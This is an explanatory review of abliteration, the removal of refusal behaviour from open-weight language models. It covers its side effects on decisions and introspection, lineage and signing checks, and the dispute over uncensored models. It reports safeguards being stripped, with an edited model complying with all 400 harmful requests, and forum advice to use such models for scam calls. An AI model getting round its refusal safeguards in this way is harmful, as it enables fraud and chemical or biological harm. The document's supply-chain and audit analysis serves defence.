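In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared the official versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated versions from one Hugging Face account, huihui-ai. He hashed every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and chat template (which arranges a conversation into the text the model reads). The two Qwen templates differed but produced identical prompts. The abliterated Gemma had an older template that wrapped the instructions at the start of the prompt in brackets and turned their line breaks into visible codes. Fafuła discarded that model's results and collected them again with the official template. Without this check, he might have attributed the effects of the faulty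 template to the ablation.

The models played the research director of a fund and bet on whether a stock would rise or fall, using fixed analyst briefs and a fixed debate. Each model made 5,400 decisions, covering 60 Warsaw stocks over 18 weeks with five attempts at each decision. The original models never refused, so there were no refusals for the ablation to remove.

The abliterated models nevertheless bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had preregistered this prediction. The market rose by about 15% over the period, but both versions of each model received the same evidence, and the gap persisted in the weeks when the market fell. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both abliterated models also used fewer words of doubt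 when criticising their own decisions, though Fafuła chose the list of such words only after the run.

The study covers one task in one language. Every abliterated model in it came from huihui-ai, whose procedure is not fully public, which limits what the results show about ablation. Comparing hashes shows that the weights differ but not how, and Fafuła reports no breakdown of ΔW. If huihui-ai did anything besides removing a refusal direction, some of the optimism could come from that. The subtraction check would help settle the question.

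*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that ablating the refusal direction in Gemma 3 27B had a side effect on a quite different ability, detecting injected thoughts. Researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the model's residual stream and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The original model reported one in 10.8% of the trials with an injection, and the ablated model did so in 63.8%. The share of trials in which the model also named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. A greater readiness to say yes explains at most a small part of the increase, because the model said yes in only 7.3% of trials without an injection, up from 0%.

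The researchers had suspected that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. They saw similar results in four more models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The ablation also made Gemma incoherent when they injected concepts more strongly.

The size of an edit does not predict its side effects. The Gemma 4 version with 12 changed matrices failed to finish its reasoning on 24% of school math problems, compared with 7.6% for the original, and scored 14.3 points lower on TruthfulQA. An accurate model card would still describe the change as a small rank-one edit.

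### What lineage records and signatures establish

The subtraction check requires knowing which model the candidate came from. Hugging Face gives uploaders a field to name the parent model, but Bin Adil and Aamir point out that it is optional and nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier survey in which more than 60% of the models on the hub documented no parent. When the field is filled in, it provides a useful hypothesis, and comparing the weights easily reveals an entry that names an unrelated model.

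A correct parent entry may still leave earlier edits unexplained. Heretic qp 1B lists another individual's upload as its parent, not a model from a large developer. Subtracting that parent explains only the last edit, so the auditor has to repeat the check on the parent. Hugging Face also lists the model as a fine-tune, a label that does not distinguish an edit of the weights from retraining.

Comparing weights can identify a model's parent when the record is missing. modelDNA picked the right parent for all 13 models in its main test. It wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs, though its true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake such a tool can make, so modelDNA reports a contradiction only when the uploader has named a parent and the weights are strong evidence against that claim.

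They also report a baseline with every score because of a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics from a Huawei model and an Alibaba model, and people argued over that number for days before anyone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 that is usual for unrelated models. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. A remainder from the subtraction check also needs to be reported with the expected rounding error.

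Lineage tools do not check edits. An ablation that changes a matrix by 1.6% leaves the old and new weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.9999. If two files use different number formats and their similarity is above 0.999, modelDNA treats one as a copy of the other saved at another precision. It misclassified one light fine-tune for this reason. It would probably find the right parent of an abliterated model but miss the ablation.

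Model cards depend on the honesty of whoever last uploaded the file. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) points out that somebody who redistributes a checkpoint can falsify its card. In the case of the third invented checkpoint, one person could have labelled the model properly and another could have uploaded it again without the label.

Signatures are stronger evidence, but of something narrower. *Sentry* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the publisher hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key, and the recipient recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If both checks pass, the file is the one the key's owner signed. An auditor needs this assurance for the reference model, but for the candidate it shows only who signed the file, since a distributor can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

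The OpenSSF Model Signing specification is a standard for this, and it covers the hashes of all the files in a model's folder. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way, according to a source cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking signatures at download is still a manual step.

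A signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that distributors often sign the weights but not the chat templates and other settings, which people keep changing afterwards. Fafuła's faulty template was an accident of this kind. Signing the whole folder and verifying it when the model runs would protect the templates and settings too. However, converting the model to another format produces new files with new hashes, which the publisher's signature does not cover.

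### The dispute over circulation

People who make uncensored models mainly make arguments about usefulness and control. Labonne (2024), whose article *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration* popularised the method, writes that refusals are crucial for preventing misuse but make a model less flexible and responsive. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told NPR in a story carried by WXXI News that AI models are tools comparable to search engines, and that a very small group of companies decides what they may say. He argued that existing power structures would become permanent if only the powerful had unrestricted models. He was working on ways to keep Heretic available if platforms took abliterated models down.

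Security testers have a more specific reason to use abliterated models, since a model that refuses to write an attack is little use for rehearsing one. Abliteration.ai sells access to modified open-weight models, and its co-founder told TechCrunch that the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating bad actors, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Fafuła's results give testers reason to be careful, because an abliterated model may also judge risks differently from the original.

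Critics point to misuse. Besides the chat-room claim about explosives, WXXI News reports that a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. Users on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, has seen abliterated models respond cheerfully to plans for a bomb, and worries more about this encouragement than about the information. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted by SC Media, compares such models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm.

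These are individual reports and predictions, and nobody can say how common the misuse is, because the models run on users' own computers, where no developer can see the requests. People have also used ordinary chatbots to plan mass violence, so those are not a clean baseline for comparison. The evidence on what the edit changes is firmer. In a standard test of 400 harmful requests, the model that DreamFast edited complied with 123 before the edit and all 400 after it. For requests about chemical and biological harm, the rate rose from 5% to 100%. An automatic classifier judged compliance, and its judgements do not establish that a small model's instructions would work.

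Hubs can restrict models built for harmful purposes, according to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. The report also warns that "once weights are public, distinguishing legitimate from malicious uses can be difficult" (quoted by WXXI News). Services such as Abliteration.ai could in principle verify their customers' identities, but SC Media reports that the company has not yet introduced robust checks. It does offer a moderation layer in which customers can set their own limits. Customers use the models through a browser or a programming interface and never receive the weights, so they cannot compare them with the original model's weights and have to trust the company's description of its models.
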